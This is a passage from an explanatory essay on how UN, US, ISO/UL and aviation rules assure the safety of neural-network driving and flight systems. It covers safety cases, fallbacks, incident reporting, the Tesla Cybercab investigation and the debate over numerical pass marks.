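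Regulators also examine the company. *UN Automated Driving Regulation* (Gardner, 2026) describes a compulsory safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life. Authorities audit these procedures, including how the company trains the people who make safety decisions. The audits resemble development assurance in aviation because both provide only indirect evidence of how well the product performs.

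The direct evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument divides a broad claim into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft global regulation.

One small claim might be that a car travelling at 50 km/h will stop for a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead. If the car starts braking within half a second, it stops in about 19 metres, covering 7 metres before braking and 12 metres while braking at 8 metres per second squared. On a wet road, where it might brake at only 5 metres per second squared, it needs 26 metres and the claim is false. The manufacturer would therefore need to lower the car's speed in rain and show with test results that the network reliably reacts within half a second.

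Any of the four kinds of evidence can support such a claim. The manufacturer could inject faults into the computer, prove a limit on the network's output, describe an independent braking system or cite the record of an earlier model. The rules don't specify how much of each is enough.

### Failures, tests and reports

The UN rules are more specific about fallbacks. If a failure or another problem prevents the car from driving on safely, it must reach a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for the minimal-risk stop. Examples in the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking space.

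The draft global regulation also required a car to stay still after a collision unless a police officer or other safety agent directed it to move. This rule would have applied to the Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, if the taxi had recognised what kind of collision it was in. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, objected that help may be slow to arrive in parts of the United States.

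Manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and show that their simulator is realistic enough for the claims they base on it. NVIDIA's misleading simulations in 2019 are a good argument for this rule. Authorities can also run their own tests, including some at the edge of the operational design domain or outside it.

The draft guidance calls for a root-cause analysis if the system collides with something during the manufacturer's road tests or the authority's tests. If the system contributed to the collision, the manufacturer must show how it has dealt with the cause before getting approval. This could be difficult for an end-to-end network. Japan told the UN drafting group in October 2026 that the decisions of such networks are hard to inspect and their accidents hard to explain, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Japan also proposed that the group consider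 specific requirements for them.

The manufacturer still has duties after approval. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, describes three kinds of report in the draft: prompt notice of critical events, short-term reports on serious ones, and periodic reports on trends. The car must also record safety-related data for investigators.

SAE proposed guidance for these reports, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), that would treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity justified doing so. Waymo's school-bus fault caused no known collisions, so under this guidance the company would have had to judge how dangerous it was to pass a bus while children might be crossing.

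Software updates raise a related problem, because an approval applies to the system the authority examined. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) reports WP.29's earlier recommendation that an update should not significantly change an approved function without a new certification. It can be hard to decide which changes are significant. For example, Waymo's August 2025 release affected how its cars behaved around school buses because it interacted with an older feature.

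### What ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 add

The UN rules require a safety case, and voluntary standards help engineers write one. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to trained components and treats the data as needing its own requirements and checks.

For NVIDIA's steering network, a data requirement might specify a minimum number of training images with the sun low and directly ahead, on both dry and wet roads. Engineers would check that the training data included them, test the network on similar images not used in training, and add to the requirement if cars in service performed poorly in other lighting. The older standards give much less guidance on this work.

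UL 4600, first published in April 2020, is a US standard for judging the safety case of a vehicle that drives without human supervision. It lists many hazards and common mistakes that the safety case must address. It also calls for an independent assessment and for companies to measure whether the safety case's assumptions remain true in service. In the pedestrian example, the company would track its cars' reaction times and reopen the safety case if they rose above half a second.

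Near misses can supply such measurements much sooner than collisions. The European Commission presented a test of this idea in October 2026, using a study of human drivers that recorded 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning it would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random normal drive about 88% of the time. A measure like this could give early warning, but it might not work as well for the new kinds of mistake that a network makes.

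Neither standard sets a maximum crash rate. A company can follow both and still leave the reviewer to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### US self-certification and the Cybercab

In the United States, no federal authority approves a car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall. Inside Global Tech reported that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force as of May 2026.

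On 3 September 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in its Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel, brake pedal or mirrors. NHTSA opened an investigation a day later into whether the cars met federal standards, according to ABC News' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026). The agency said it would "examine the process and technical data" behind Tesla's self-certification.

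The investigation therefore concerns the car's equipment and Tesla's paperwork, not how well its network drives. NHTSA is investigating Tesla's driving software separately. One investigation covers crashes in fog, sun glare and other poor visibility, including one that killed a pedestrian. Another covers cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. These investigations began after the incidents, whereas an authority applying Regulation 185 would review evidence about the software before the cars went on sale.

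Alongside the new rules, WP.29 amended roughly 90 existing regulations so that they also work for vehicles without a driver's seat or controls, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. In the US, companies have told NHTSA that requirements for manual controls hold back driverless cars, Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports.

The United States supported the new global regulation but isn't obliged to adopt the whole text. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to begin its own process and can notify WP.29 if it decides against adoption. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management, and is accepting comments until July 2027.

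| Kind of evidence | Aviation | UN road rules | US federal road rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of failed parts | Existing hardware and system rules apply | Car must respond safely to failures | No rule for driving networks |
| Proof | Optional | Optional part of the safety case | None required |
| Fallback | Extra protection where engineers can't fully explain the network | Car must be able to reach a mitigated risk condition | No rule for driving networks |
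| Tests and operating record | Tests before approval, data recording in service | Tests before approval, monitoring and reports afterwards | Crash reports and investigations after sale |

The sectors may differ partly because they have different alternatives to a network. An aircraft maker can use the collision-avoidance table itself or compress it exactly, so it loses little by avoiding a network. A carmaker has no comparable table for recognising pedestrians. Human drivers also have collisions often enough that an imperfect network could still save lives, while mid-air collisions between airliners are already extremely rare.

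### Should the road rules have a pass mark?

Carmakers and consumer advocates both say the UN's comparison with a human driver is too vague. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says it "lacks objective measurement criteria", and Consumer Reports says it needs such criteria before NHTSA can use it.

Whether a fleet passes could depend on which human driver it is compared with. In the insurers' study, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than the average human driver overall, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. If the comparison is with a careful driver who has half as many crashes as the average one, the whole fleet passes but the San Francisco cars fail, whereas both pass if the careful driver has only 20% fewer.

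The carmakers want measurable tests for particular traffic situations and object to rules about their internal procedures. They point out that US law requires safety standards to be objective enough for a company to check its own compliance. Consumer Reports instead wants an independent review of each safety case, because a manufacturer could otherwise approve its own. It also wants companies to report the miles their vehicles drive.

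Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). According to the guidance, the right method depends on the system's design and the manufacturer's argument.

A numerical limit on deaths would also be hard to apply before approval, since a new system would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches the human rate. A limit for particular tests would be easier to check, but a manufacturer could tune its network to those tests. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international federation of motoring clubs, calls the rules a beginning and says the real test will be how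 the systems perform in operation.

Regulators should still write clear rules. In September 2026 the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no instructions for assessing them, and assessment instructions that match no requirement. The drafting group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029.

China has already gone further than the template with its mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 cars, published on 30 July 2026. The standard will apply to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it requires a level 3 car to be able to change lanes and stop at the roadside if the driver doesn't take over, unless a severe failure makes this unsafe.

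### Does aviation shut out useful systems?

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work in the aviation industry, warn that aviation's caution could keep helpful systems out of aircraft, such as those that find casualties in difficult conditions or detect obstacles that a helicopter crew can't see. Conventional software does these jobs poorly. They also warn that if the FAA and EASA demand different evidence, the cost of satisfying both could make some systems uneconomic.

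EASA excludes levels A and B because aviation has little experience with trained networks and no accepted way to assure them at those levels. It intends to review the limit as methods improve. The joint committee likewise describes its level C limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology.

Critics can reply that nobody will gain experience with critical networks while regulators exclude them. Less critical uses can supply some of that experience, but slowly. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year with the same level C network. By the 3/T rule, ten years without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the figure associated with level B. Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁹, the figure for level A, would take 1,000 years. Regulators would therefore need other evidence, such as proofs or an independent fallback, before they could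 allow a network to perform the most critical functions.
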